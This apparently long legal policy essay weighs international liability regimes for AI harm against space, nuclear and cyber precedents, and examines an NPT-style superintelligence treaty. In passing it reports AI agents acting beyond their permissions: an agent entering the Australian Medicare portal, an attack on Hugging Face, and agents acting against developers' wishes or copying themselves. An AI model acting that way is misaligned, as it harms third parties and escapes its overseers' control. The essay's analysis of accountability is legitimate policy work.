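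Talks began almost a year after Canada made its claim, and took three sessions in 1980. On 2 April 1981, the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million, just under half of the claim and about a fifth of what the operation had cost. Canada accepted the money "in full and final settlement of all matters connected with" the satellite's disintegration. The settlement protocol does not mention the Convention. Soviet officials had admitted in 1978 that debris found in Canada came from their satellite, but as *After the Fall* points out, the settlement did not expressly acknowledge legal liability.

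*The "Liability Convention" in a Clash with Practice* considers the Convention a reliable basis for settling such disputes, but takes the 1981 agreement as evidence that states had never really applied it. This may be a little harsh, since the Soviet Union paid Canada without Canada having to show that a Soviet engineer had made a mistake, and the threat of a claims commission probably helped. But the terms do not show how much the Convention contributed. They also do not support Canada's argument about a general principle, because a government that pays without admitting liability has not accepted that the law required it to pay.

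### Who launches an AI system?

Suppose a company in state A trains a model, runs it on rented servers in state B, and sells access to a business in state C. The business uses the model as an agent, but the agent goes wrong and disables the control systems of a port in state D, causing $900 million of damage. The governments of A, B and C all took reasonable care, so D has no claim under the existing rules.

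A launching-state rule would help D only if the treaty defined a launch. A rocket leaves the ground once, from one place, but an AI system has at least three comparable moments: when the developer releases the model, when the servers start to run it, and when a user gives it a task. If the launch is the release, A is liable. If it is the running of the model, B is liable, because the system used its territory or facility. If it is the user's instruction, C is liable. A treaty that adapted all four of the Convention's tests could easily make all three states liable.

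D could then demand the whole $900 million from any of them, and would probably choose the richest. If that is A, it could seek contributions from B and C. Each state would pay $300 million if the treaty borrowed the formula for collisions and nobody could establish fault. That is a lot for B to pay for hosting a data center, and developing countries objected to much the same thing after Bhopal. C only had a customer in its territory. The drafters could spare B and C by defining a launch as the release alone, but D would then depend entirely on A for compensation.

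Cloud companies often run models on servers close to their customers, so B and D may be the same country. The Convention does not cover damage to a launching state's own nationals. If an AI treaty copied this exclusion carelessly, people in D could lose their protection because a foreign company had rented a data centre there.

In the Medicare case, the United States would have been liable under almost any definition, since an American company built the agent and gave it the task. Australia would still have had to show damage, which the Convention defines as death, injury, or loss of or damage to property. It could have adapted Canada's argument that the cost of cleaning up counts as damage when a foreign object makes property unfit for use. But that argument would have been weaker for a server that needed repair than for land strewn with pieces of a reactor.

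Open-weight models are a harder case. Suppose the developer in A releases one, and a stranger in state E removes its safeguards by further training and uses the modified model, on servers in state F, to attack D's port. If the rule works as it does in space, A is still liable, because the Convention has no defence for interference by third parties and sets no end date for a launching state's liability. It also counts component parts as space objects, so A could not easily argue that the modified model had become someone else's. A would be liable for harm caused by strangers it could not identify, for as long as copies of the model existed.

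The treaty could instead treat the modification as a new launch from E. This would tie liability more closely to control, but E might be unable to pay, and if nobody could trace the stranger, D might have no one to claim from. A would also have less reason to care what its companies publish. Tran describes a milder case, in which a Southeast Asian company uses an American developer's open model to build a medical chatbot that gives wrong health information. The local company's liability is fairly clear, but Tran regards the foreign developer's as unsettled.

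A compromise might keep A liable for modifications that were easy and foreseeable, such as removing safeguards, but not where the stranger had in effect built a new system. A tribunal would then have to decide what A should have foreseen, which would bring back much of the inquiry into care that strict liability is supposed to avoid.

### Liability for cyber operations

Lawyers have tried to extend liability without wrongdoing to computer networks before. Walton's *Duties Owed* (2017) used the example of the November 2014 attack on Sony Pictures, which the American government attributed to North Korea. The attackers destroyed 3,000 computers and 800 servers, leaked confidential documents, and demanded that Sony withdraw a comedy about North Korea. Walton argued that it was hard to say which rule of international law the attack had broken, since it fell short of both a use of force and an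 unlawful intervention. She cited 2015 figures in which only 2.4% of cyber attacks took place in a war or caused physical damage approaching a use of force.

Walton proposed holding states liable without having to establish a wrong. She argued that customary law already contains a duty to prevent and redress transboundary harm. A state would be liable under this duty if harmful effects crossed a border, were more severe than states normally tolerate, and had a close enough causal link to the activity. The link need not be physical, and the harm could be intangible. She thought this approach would appeal to states on practical grounds and direct attention to repairing the damage.

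The International Law Commission developed this kind of liability for accidents in useful industries, so it fits poorly with deliberate acts such as wiping a foreign company's computers. Walton acknowledges that intent is a complication. There is also little support for a customary duty to pay without fault. CCDCOE's *Transboundary harm*, a reference entry from a NATO-linked cyber defence centre, treats the duty as established. But its leading precedent is *Trail Smelter*, where the governments had settled Canada's responsibility before the arbitration, and several of its footnotes cite Walton.

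Walton's proposal covers only state-sponsored attacks, so it would exclude the Medicare breach. *Time to Treat Hackers Like Satellites* (2025), from the Lieber Institute at the US military academy at West Point, goes further and proposes Articles VI and VII of the Outer Space Treaty as a model for cyber operations. Because Article VI covers private activity, a state would have to supervise its companies and could not disclaim responsibility for what they did.

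Neither proposal was written for AI systems that act on their own. McGill University's *Artificial Intelligence in Outer Space* considers whether a software developer's state could be responsible under Article VI for AI used in space. Tran discusses compensation for AI harm across borders, but draws on nuclear power, vaccines, financial crises and the environment rather than space law. A launching-state rule for AI is therefore still closer to an analogy than a draft treaty.

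### Why states have refused a general rule

The International Law Commission finished its work on compensation in 2006 with eight principles, which the Centre for International Law's *2006 Draft Principles on the Allocation of Loss* (2006) reproduces. They are meant to secure "prompt and adequate compensation" for victims abroad, even when the state where the activity took place had met its duty of prevention. But under the principles, the operator should pay, without proof of fault, and should carry insurance or other financial security. The state should ensure that these arrangements exist and that more money is available if they prove insufficient.

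Even this is only a recommendation. In its commentary, the Commission explained that states were more likely to accept the substance as non-binding principles. It had not tried to determine which of them were already customary law. It also observed that states accept state liability "essentially in the case of outer space activities", which is hard to reconcile with the general principle that Canada had asserted over Cosmos 954. Opinion does not seem to have changed much since. *State Responsibility for Internationally Wrongful Acts Related to Climate Change* (2025) describes rules of strict liability for environmental harm from lawful activities as "rare and exceptional" and finds that states have shown limited interest in a comprehensive regime.

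Supporters can reply that states rejected a general rule covering everything from dams to chemical plants, not a rule for AI. Principle 7 encourages separate treaties for particular hazardous activities, and the 1972 space rules show that states sometimes agree to one. But conditions in 1972 were unusually favourable. Few countries could launch anything, governments ran most of the launches, and a satellite was unlikely to hit anyone. AI resembles space in that few states host frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. However, private companies do most of the development, incidents are already happening, and a treaty would most need the support of the states that would pay the most under it.

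### Harm without a crash site

Canada had a fragment with Cyrillic lettering on it, and the Soviet Union had reported the launch to the United Nations. An AI system may leave no comparable evidence. Tran argues that errors in a base model spread through the many products built on it, causing harms that are "difficult to localize, either technically or legally". Even under strict liability, D would have to find out whose model had been in its port. A treaty could require states to register powerful models, as they register satellites, so that each had a known state of origin. Registration would help trace a company's own agents, but would help less with a copy modified by a stranger.

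Another obstacle is that the 2006 Principles, like the Commission's articles on prevention, are limited to physical consequences. However, CCDCOE reports that the Tallinn Manual's experts agreed that a cyber operation can cause transboundary harm without physical damage. The manual is an unofficial but influential guide to the law of cyber operations. An AI treaty could settle whether non-physical harm counts by listing the harms it covers.

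### Limiting what a state would owe

A satellite falls only once, and most of the Earth's surface is uninhabited, whereas an AI model can run in thousands of places, so a single fault could injure people in many countries at the same time. If a treaty on AI required full compensation without a cap, as the Liability Convention does, a government could not estimate how much it was agreeing to pay, and it might refuse to sign, or sign and later withdraw.

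The 2006 Principles contain most of what drafters would need to keep states' liability manageable. They apply only to "significant" damage, allow limits on liability, and list the main losses covered: death and injury, damage to property and the environment, and the reasonable costs of response and restoration. Suppose an AI treaty set a threshold of $100 million and a cap of $10 billion per incident. The liable state would pay nothing for a $60 million incident, the full amount for a $3 billion incident, and $10 billion for a $50 billion disaster, leaving victims to bear the remaining $40 billion.

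The cap therefore limits compensation in exactly the disasters for which the argument from unavoidable risk is strongest. The Commission recognised this problem, and thought extra funding particularly important where liability is limited. A list of covered harms seems better for victims than a cap. If it included only death, injury, physical damage and response costs, it would cover deaths caused by a hospital network failure and repairs to D's port, but not the port's lost trade or harm from disinformation. These are large gaps, but states disagree most about such losses, and tribunals would find them hardest to measure.

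Tran raises a different objection, that state-backed compensation could make the public bear the losses from AI while companies keep the profits. Companies might then take more risks, and governments might compete to offer them weaker rules. Tran finds much more academic support for compensation without fault than for making the state underwrite all of it. The main exceptions are cases where the government is closely involved in the activity or benefits directly from it, such as when it deploys an AI system itself.

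A government could meet this objection by recovering what it paid from the developer, or by charging developers in advance. The injured state would still benefit from having another state as its debtor, because a company can go bankrupt. But if the developer will ultimately pay, it may be simpler to make it liable from the start. The Future of Life Institute (2026) does this in a model bill for American states, which applies similar reasoning about dangerous activities to AI developers.

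## The view that companies should pay first

A treaty could take the same approach as the Future of Life Institute's bill. The company behind an AI system would pay for the harm the system does abroad and carry insurance to cover it, and the company's government would pay only if the company's money ran out. States already have treaties of this kind for nuclear power.

The main argument is that companies control the risk. A developer decides how to train a model, what to test and which systems an agent can reach, while a government can only influence those decisions through rules. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes liability as a direct financial incentive to look for risks and build protections before release. A claim against a company also does not require diplomacy. Australia could have sued OpenAI over the Medicare breach without accusing the United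 States of wrongdoing, and a private victim would not have to persuade a government to take up the case.

The companies' control is far from complete. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, cites a Reuters report that OpenAI took nearly a week to realise it was responsible for the attack on Hugging Face. By then, Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. But nobody else was better placed to notice, and a company that expects to pay for such attacks has a reason to watch its agents more closely. Porcaro argues that American courts should treat advanced AI as ultrahazardous because some risk to digital infrastructure will remain whatever developers do.

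### How the nuclear conventions work

The main treaties are the Paris Convention of 1960 (whose members are mostly Western European), the Vienna Convention of 1963, and the Convention on Supplementary Compensation of 1997. They share the same basic rules. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Unofficial Consolidated Texts of the Paris and Brussels Supplementary Conventions as Amended* (2005) gives the Paris version in full.

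Under Article 3, the operator of a nuclear installation is strictly liable once a claimant proves that an incident there caused the damage. A public authority has designated the operator in advance, so there is no dispute about who it is.

Article 6 then places all the liability on that operator, an arrangement lawyers call channelling. Victims cannot sue the firm that designed the reactor or supplied a faulty valve. The operator can recover its costs from such a firm only if their contract expressly allows it, but can always pursue an individual who meant to cause the damage. Victims therefore have one defendant, and insurers need to cover only one company per site.

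Channelling can also protect people who were at fault. Germany, Austria and Greece reserved the right to keep others liable, provided that the operator's insurance or the state covered them. Tran reads the German and Austrian resistance as a principled objection that the rule puts efficient compensation ahead of justice.

A nuclear operator has few defences under the Paris Convention. Tran describes the convention as rejecting exemptions for war and natural disasters, but Article 9 still exempts damage directly due to armed conflict, hostilities, civil war or insurrection. If an AI treaty copied this article, developers could argue that state-backed hackers who misused a model were engaged in hostilities.

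The operator must carry insurance or other financial security for at least €700 million per incident, though a government may set a lower figure for less dangerous installations. That amount has applied since 1 January 2022, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *New treaties to strengthen rights of people affected by nuclear accidents* (2021). Because the convention sets only a minimum, a government can cap liability at €700 million, set a higher cap or set no cap. If the insurance fails to pay, the state where the installation is located must make up the difference, up to the same €700 million.

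Claims normally go to a single court in the country where the incident occurred. Its judgment is enforceable in every other member state, and courts there may not reopen the merits. A foreign government can sue on behalf of its residents if they agree. Victims have 30 years to claim for death or injury and 10 years for other damage.

### An accident in figures

Most members of the Paris Convention also belong to the Brussels Supplementary Convention, which adds public money to the compensation operators pay. Suppose a reactor in country A causes €2 billion of damage, €1.5 billion of it in A and €500 million in neighbouring country B. Both countries belong to both conventions, and A caps its operators' liability at €700 million.

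Victims from both countries claim in the same court in A. The operator's insurer pays the first €700 million. A's treasury pays the next €500 million, and all the members of the Brussels Convention, including A, together pay a further €300 million. These payments total €1.5 billion, leaving €500 million of the damage uncompensated. A may decide how to divide the shortfall among the victims, but it may not discriminate by nationality. If it reduced every claim by a quarter, B's victims would receive €375 million.

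The formula for the joint €300 million gives 35% weight to national income and 65% to the thermal power of each country's reactors. A country with 20% of the group's income and 40% of its reactor power would pay 33%, or €99 million. An AI treaty could use computing capacity instead of reactor power, so that the countries with the largest data centres would pay the most.

The 1997 convention, in force since 2015, works in a similar way but is open to all states. According to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the state where the installation is located must ensure that at least 300 million special drawing rights (the International Monetary Fund's unit of account), or roughly $400 million, are available. The amended Vienna Convention has the same minimum. Beyond that amount, all members contribute to an international fund, and countries that generate nuclear power provide more than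 90% of the money. Half of the fund is reserved for victims outside the country where the installation is located. A similar reserve would be valuable in an AI treaty, because a few countries host most of the developers and harm could occur anywhere.

The treaties on oil spills rely less on taxpayers. A tanker's owner must carry insurance and is strictly liable up to a limit based on the ship's size. Above that limit, an international fund pays, using money from companies that receive large quantities of oil by sea. Total compensation can reach 203 million special drawing rights per spill, or 750 million in countries that have joined a supplementary fund. The AI equivalent would be a levy on developers or on large buyers of computing power.

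The nuclear industry had a reason to accept these rules. Tran recounts that American companies hesitated to build reactors in the 1950s because neither insurers nor the government would take on unlimited losses. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 combined private insurance of $50–65 million with a federal guarantee, and the companies went ahead. AI developers have invested heavily without any such protection, so governments have less to offer them in return for accepting strict liability. Developers might become more interested in a treaty that caps their liability if domestic courts began to award large sums against them.

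### Who is the operator of an AI system?

Nuclear liability falls on large companies that own expensive plants, whereas the business running an AI system may be a start-up using another company's model. Tran doubts that small firms, especially in poorer countries, could absorb the losses, and considers choosing a liable party close to "practically infeasible".

Tran's doubts seem too pessimistic for frontier developers. These companies are few, have far more money than most of their customers, and decide what safeguards their models have. A treaty could list them by name, as governments designate nuclear operators. It could then make a developer pay even when a criminal misused its model, and let the developer recover the money from the criminal. Tran's doubts are more convincing for open-weight models and for small companies that modify them.

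Even for frontier models, an exclusive rule would let a hospital escape liability altogether if it ignored a developer's warnings and gave an agent control of its ventilators. The German reservation offers a way to avoid this problem, because it allows a country to keep others liable as long as someone has paid for their cover.

A treaty would also have to define an AI incident. Nuclear damage has to result from radiation, which instruments can detect, whereas a hospital network can fail because of an AI agent, an old server or both. Under the Paris Convention, if a nuclear incident and another accident together cause damage that nobody can reasonably separate, the operator is liable for all of it. An AI treaty could adopt the same rule, but the claimant would first have to show that an AI agent was involved.

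### Where domestic law stands

Without a treaty, victims depend on domestic law. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in October that the Trump administration wants lawsuits rather than new rules to keep AI safe. But experts told the press that American law might not cover AI agents that act against their developers' wishes, and members of Congress were drafting bills.

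Most such lawsuits would be for negligence, in which the claimant must prove that the company did not take reasonable care. Ramakrishnan defends negligence, with qualifications, as the most general and flexible claim available under American common law. It already applies to new technologies, and a careful developer faces little risk of liability under it. But a court would have trouble deciding what reasonable care meant for an experimental agent like the one that entered the Medicare portal, because developers have had little time to establish common practices.

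Weil's *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (October 2026) called for three changes to make AI companies answer for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks. Weil's general framework, summarised in the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*, consists of strict liability, insurance requirements that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities, and punitive damages for uninsurable risks. *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) makes similar recommendations but would limit strict liability to some AI harms and compulsory insurance to certain uses.

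*When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) found that important gaps remained in liability for AI agents, especially for the developers of the underlying models. Victims often have an easier claim against the business that uses an AI system. In 2024, for example, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable for a policy that its chatbot had invented. A model's developer can argue that it never dealt with the victim and did not decide how the business would use the model.

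California's AB 316 prevents people from disclaiming responsibility by pointing to an AI system's autonomy (Srinivasan, 2026). But the law does not settle who pays when agents from several developers cause harm together. Srinivasan suggests that legislators could make all the developers liable for the whole loss, divide the loss by fault, or presume that the developer of the coordinating agent is mainly responsible. All three options require records that connect each agent to a company. *How to Count AIs* treats making that connection as the first problem for the law to solve, because agents can copy themselves, split and merge.

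There are also objections to making developers pay more. An article in Lawfare argues that developers cannot charge for all the future benefits of their work, so imposing liability too readily could delay improvements that would benefit everyone. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, warns that strict liability could leave the people it protects worse off if their insurance costs rose by more than the extra safety was worth. Both objections are weaker for victims abroad, because people who never bought the product do not pay its higher price and may get little of the benefit.

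The European Union has gone further than the United States, though not as far as it once planned. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help victims prove fault, partly by letting courts presume that a company's breach of its duties had caused the harm. The Commission announced in 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

The EU has adopted a revised Product Liability Directive, which makes producers strictly liable for defective products and treats software, including AI, as a product. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, according to Agent Liability EU's *Who is liable when an AI agent makes a mistake*. Claimants must still show a defect, but courts can presume one if the technology makes proof excessively difficult. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, victims can claim from its importer or representative in the EU.

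The directive would not help with a breach like the one in Australia, even if it happened in Europe. Only individuals can claim compensation under it, not governments or companies, and only for death, injury, damage to property and the loss of private data. OpenAI's agent was also an internal model that the company had never put on the market. Some of the most dangerous systems may be unreleased too, since developers test models before they sell them.

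### Suing across a border

In 2023, an Australian mayor considered suing OpenAI for defamation after ChatGPT falsely implicated him in a foreign bribery scandal. He did not go ahead. Tran uses the episode to show that even a small claim raises questions about which court should hear it and which country's law applies.

Those questions have reasonably clear answers when the damage is physical. Suppose the $900 million port failure took place in Australia and involved an American developer's agent. The port's owner could sue in Australia, whose courts can hear claims against foreign companies over damage that occurs there. The court would probably apply Australian law as the law of the place of the wrong. EU countries generally apply the law of the country where the damage occurs. Tran points out, however, that countries differ in what they compensate, so victims of the same faulty model could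 receive very different sums.

Enforcement is easy if the developer has enough money or property in the country. In June 2026, a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries and rejected the argument that users could check the answers themselves (Schneier 2026, *AI and Liability*). Google does a lot of business in Germany, so it could hardly ignore the ruling.

If the developer has no assets in Australia, the port's owner must seek to enforce the judgment in the United States. The United States has signed but not ratified the 2019 Hague convention on foreign judgments, and no treaty obliges American courts to enforce the judgment, so the matter is left to state law. California, like most states, will generally enforce a final foreign judgment for money if the foreign court had jurisdiction and followed a fair procedure. These rules don't cover fines or taxes, so an Australian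 regulator that fined the company would find it harder to collect than the port's owner would. The mayor would have had trouble too, because a 2010 federal law prevents American courts from enforcing foreign defamation judgments that fall short of American free-speech standards.

The port's owner could avoid this by suing in California from the start, but an American judge might dismiss the case because Australia is a more convenient place for a trial. A New York court did this in 1986, when it dismissed the Bhopal disaster victims' claims against Union Carbide in favour of the Indian courts. In 1989, the company settled with the Indian government for $470 million, though India had asked for more than $3 billion.

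A treaty on the nuclear model would make enforcement much simpler, but its rule that a single court hears all claims could hurt foreign victims. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, warned that after an accident at sea, victims might have to claim in a country thousands of miles away, where the limit on liability could be as low as $5 million. The 1997 convention dealt with this by giving the coastal state jurisdiction over accidents in its economic zone. If an AI treaty treated an incident as occurring at the data centre, the port's owner would have to sue in the United States. It would be better to give jurisdiction to the country where the harm occurred, or to the worst-affected country if there were several.

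### The state as insurer of last resort

Even if every country would enforce a judgment against a company, victims could collect no more than the company and its insurers can pay. Suppose a developer and its insurers could pay at most $20 billion, and its systems had a 1% chance each year of causing $200 billion of damage. The expected loss would be $2 billion a year, but the developer and its insurers would bear only $200 million of it. They would have no financial reason to spend $500 million a year on a measure that removed the risk. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* concludes that ordinary liability is ineffective at regulating risks this large.

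Punitive damages are meant to restore the incentive. When an AI system does limited harm in a way that could easily have become a catastrophe, the court would make the company pay for both the harm and the risk it took. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $100 billion of uninsurable damage, and a 1 in 10 chance of a smaller accident that gives warning of it. The uninsurable risk has an expected cost of $100 million. A court could charge the company for that risk by adding $1 billion to the damages for the smaller accident, because a 1 in 10 chance of paying $1 billion also has an expected cost of $100 million.

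A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI argues that American state courts could adopt this approach themselves, even where the company was not malicious or reckless. It acknowledges that people may doubt whether the calculation is practical. A jury would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened, and experts' estimates of such chances differ by a factor of a hundred or more. Punitive damages also do not compensate the victims of the catastrophe itself, since the money goes to the claimants in the smaller case.

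Insurance could pay those victims, but only if insurers sell it. Tran found insurers, including some at Lloyd's of London, developing policies for AI errors such as false statements by chatbots. By September 2026, *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) described insurers as retreating from AI and proposed four policies to build an American market for AI insurance. Both accounts can be true, because insurers can use experience to price a chatbot's mistakes but have no experience with an AI disaster that affects many customers at once.

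Dattani (2026), in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, suggests that frontier companies set up their own mutual insurer. With their money at stake, they would have reason to enforce safety standards, review each other's incidents and share research. This could improve safety even if the fund were modest. But a mutual insurer with so few members could not spread a very large loss widely, and companies that train their models in similar ways might suffer similar failures.

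Only governments have enough money to cover harm beyond what companies and insurers can pay. The nuclear conventions therefore require the state to pay if the insurance fails, and the Brussels Convention adds public money above €700 million. Tran calls this role "insurer of last resort". Unlike under the Space Liability Convention, the company pays first and the state knows the most it can owe. State responsibility also still applies. Article 16bis of the Paris Convention preserves states' obligations under general international law, so a government that supervised a reactor carelessly could face a separate claim from a neighbouring state.

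Tran compares the nuclear system with other ways of sharing losses. During the Covid-19 pandemic, international schemes compensated people injured by vaccines without requiring them to prove fault, including in countries with weak courts. In financial crises, states have acted through the International Monetary Fund because delay would have hurt them all. States have done much less about slow environmental damage, because each government can leave the cost to others. AI could cause harms of all these kinds, from a single wrong diagnosis to a sudden failure of infrastructure. Tran therefore expects any workable system to need several layers.

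Tran nevertheless does not propose an institution, because the political and economic barriers to a binding agreement are too great. The United States and China are competing to lead in AI and have little reason to trust each other's reports of what went wrong. Poorer countries could not meet insurance requirements like those of the Paris Convention, and countries with small AI industries would object to guaranteeing much larger ones. The nuclear treaties show that these problems can persist for decades. The Paris and Vienna systems operated separately until the late 1980s, and China still belongs to neither.

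A government that guarantees an industry's losses also needs to know what it is guaranteeing. Under the Brussels Convention, each member must list its reactors and their thermal power, and other members have three months to object to an entry. They can object with some confidence because a reactor is hard to hide. A list of AI models and the computing power behind them would be much harder for other governments to check.

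## The view that AI needs a treaty with inspectors

Some researchers and lawyers want states to commit in advance to limits on AI and to let other states check that they comply, because liability is inadequate for the worst disasters. Compensation can pay to rebuild a wrecked port, but it could not make good an AI disaster that killed a large part of humanity. The prospect of paying would also do little to prevent such a disaster, since no company could pay more than a fraction of the cost.

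A state would also breach such a promise earlier than it would breach a duty of prevention, which is breached only when the harm occurs. A state that had promised not to allow AI training above a certain size would be in breach as soon as a company on its territory exceeded the limit, while other states still had time to object.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) argues for a treaty on the basis of risk. It cites a 2023 survey of people at leading AI conferences, 38% of whom saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction if AI came to outperform people at every task. It notes that nuclear power regulators act on risks hundreds of times less likely. The survey answers are guesses, but the argument would hold even if they were ten times too high. Supporters also need to show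 that a treaty would lower the risk, and for this they usually cite the example of nuclear weapons.

### The nuclear bargain

Most proposals borrow from the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which took effect in 1970 and has 191 parties. UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, from the United Nations disarmament office, gives the text. Five parties count as nuclear-weapon states because they had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), the United Kingdom, France and China. Every other party joins as a non-nuclear-weapon state. The main promises are in five articles:

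- Under Article I, the nuclear-weapon states may not give nuclear weapons to anyone, or help other states to acquire them.
- Under Article II, the non-nuclear-weapon states may not receive or build nuclear weapons, or seek help in building them.
- Article III makes the non-nuclear-weapon states accept safeguards, the accounting, monitoring and inspection by which the IAEA checks that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. It also stops all parties from exporting nuclear material or specialised equipment to these states unless safeguards will cover the material.
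- Article IV preserves every party's right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits all of them to sharing equipment and knowledge.
- Article VI obliges all parties to negotiate in good faith towards ending the nuclear arms race and towards disarmament.

Most countries agreed to forgo nuclear weapons in exchange for civilian technology and a promise of disarmament. The drafters made this commitment much firmer than the promises these countries received. Under Article III, a state joining the treaty must start negotiating a safeguards agreement at once and have it in force within 18 months. Article VI, which covers disarmament, sets no deadline, and nobody inspects the talks.

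Under Article X of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, a party may withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its "supreme interests". It must give the other parties and the Security Council three months' notice and explain the events, but it needs nobody's agreement. A state can therefore build up a nuclear industry with the help that Article IV promises and then leave. The same clause in an AI treaty would be riskier, because three months could be long enough to complete a large training run on chips already in place.

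### What the inspectors count

The treaty leaves the details of inspection to an agreement between each state and the IAEA. Most of these agreements follow a model from the early 1970s, which relies on bookkeeping. The state declares its nuclear material and keeps accounts for each part of each plant, and inspectors compare the accounts with what they can count, weigh and measure.

Suppose a plant starts the year with 200 kg of plutonium, receives 50 kg and ships out 40 kg. Its books should show 210 kg. If the annual stocktaking finds 201 kg, 9 kg is missing. The IAEA judges such a gap against the "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a state might make one bomb. This is 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kg of plutonium, so the missing 9 kg would be a serious matter.

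A shortfall in the accounts might also be a measurement error. A large plant that processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1% could be wrong by 80 kg, enough for ten bombs, even if none had been stolen. Inspectors therefore back up the accounts with seals, cameras and unannounced visits. For plutonium or highly enriched uranium that is ready for use in a weapon, the IAEA aims to detect a diversion within about a month.

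Bookkeeping covers only material a state has declared. After the discovery of Iraq's secret programme in 1991, the IAEA's board approved a model Additional Protocol in 1997 to help inspectors look for undeclared material. A state that accepts the protocol must also report its uranium mines, its production of centrifuge parts and some research that involves no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit many more places, usually on 24 hours' notice, and take samples from surfaces, soil and water. More than 140 states have a protocol in force, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not oblige any state to accept one.

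### From the inspector to the Security Council

If the missing 9 kg turned up in a recount, the matter would end at the plant. Otherwise, the IAEA's director general would report it to the agency's 35-state Board of Governors. The board can demand urgent action from the state, such as opening a building, if the IAEA cannot verify that there was no diversion. It does not have to find that the state diverted anything, let alone made a weapon. In an ordinary claim under the law of state responsibility, by contrast, the injured state would have to prove the breach.

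When the board finds that a state has not complied, it reports this to all IAEA members, the General Assembly and the Security Council. The board can cut off technical assistance and ask for the return of IAEA-supplied material. It can also recommend suspending the state's membership privileges, which requires a two-thirds majority in the General Conference, where every IAEA member has a vote. Only the Security Council can impose sanctions that bind every country, and each of the five nuclear-weapon states can veto them. The system's record with Iraq, North Korea and Iran has been uneven.

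Nobody receives compensation at any stage. A country that spent billions on air defences because its neighbour was secretly building a bomb could not recover the money under the treaty, which has no clause on reparation. The model safeguards agreement mentions only damage that the inspections might cause. A breach of the treaty is still an internationally wrongful act, and the International Law Commission's commentary gives disarmament treaties as an example of promises so interdependent that a breach can injure every other party. But the other parties would mostly want the state to stop, and they would struggle to put a price on their insecurity.

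The nuclear treaty also holds states to account unequally. The reference entry *Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty* notes that safeguards apply only to the non-nuclear-weapon states and that the treaty provides no way of verifying what the five nuclear-weapon states do to prevent proliferation. All five have since opened some civilian plants to the IAEA, but they choose which ones. An AI treaty could not copy this arrangement, because if the leading powers were exempt, inspectors would have no access to the American and Chinese companies that train most of the advanced models.

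### A draft agreement on superintelligence

Scher and his co-authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit whose leaders argued in the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would cause human extinction. Their draft agreement defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No party may build it, permit anyone else to build it, or allow work that materially advances towards it.

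Article IV turns this into a limit on the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Training with more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations is illegal. Between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>, a developer needs approval, and below 10<sup>22</sup> it needs none. Existing models may keep running but may not receive more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations of further training. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in 2025, took about three times the 10<sup>24</sup> limit. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but they say that nobody can reliably predict this before training. They call their numbers best guesses. The IAEA's 8 kg threshold has a firmer basis in the physics of making a bomb.

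Under Article V, any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a declared facility within 120 days. At full speed, 16 of these chips would need about a week for 10<sup>22</sup> operations and about two years for 10<sup>24</sup>. A small group of undeclared chips would therefore be too slow to break the ban in a reasonable time.

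The calculation holds only while training methods stay the same. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed for a given level of ability fall by a factor of three each year. After three years, a model that now takes 10<sup>24</sup> operations would take about 4 × 10<sup>22</sup>, and the same 16 chips could train it in a month. So Article VIII also bans research into better general training methods and more efficient chips, but allows research on applications such as medical diagnosis. This ban is the most intrusive part of the proposal, but the rest probably would not last without it.

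The inspectors would come from the two leading powers, the United States and China. Both countries' inspectors must be on site for any training run that needs approval and must agree to it in writing, so either side can refuse. A French company training a medium-sized model in France would need permission from both governments. Those governments would also make up the initial Executive Council. At the IAEA, 35 states perform that council's role. Although the two countries would be in charge, the draft binds them to the same limits as everyone else, which the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not do for its five nuclear powers.

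Parties can also ask for a challenge inspection of a suspicious site. The host country must open the site within 24 hours of the council's decision, and it can be inspected this way up to 20 times a year. But the council decides by consensus, so the United States and China could each veto an inspection of their own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues modelled this clause, has a much better rule, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it. The draft relies on national intelligence services and whistleblowers to find what the inspectors miss, and it requires parties to offer whistleblowers asylum.

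A party that suspects a breach first asks for an explanation, which is due within five days. If the council then finds a violation, it may impose more monitoring, make the state give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions". Under Article XII, these can include sabotage by cyber attack, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. They must be a last resort, necessary and proportionate, and the attacking state must explain publicly what it is doing and when it will stop.

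The legal basis for the strikes is weak. Scher and colleagues rely on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the United Nations Charter, but that article refers to an armed attack, and training a model is not an armed attack. States that joined the agreement would accept the risk of a strike, since they promise not to treat such actions as aggression. But the draft also authorises action against states that never joined and so never accepted that risk. The law on countermeasures does not justify the strikes either, because it does not permit force.

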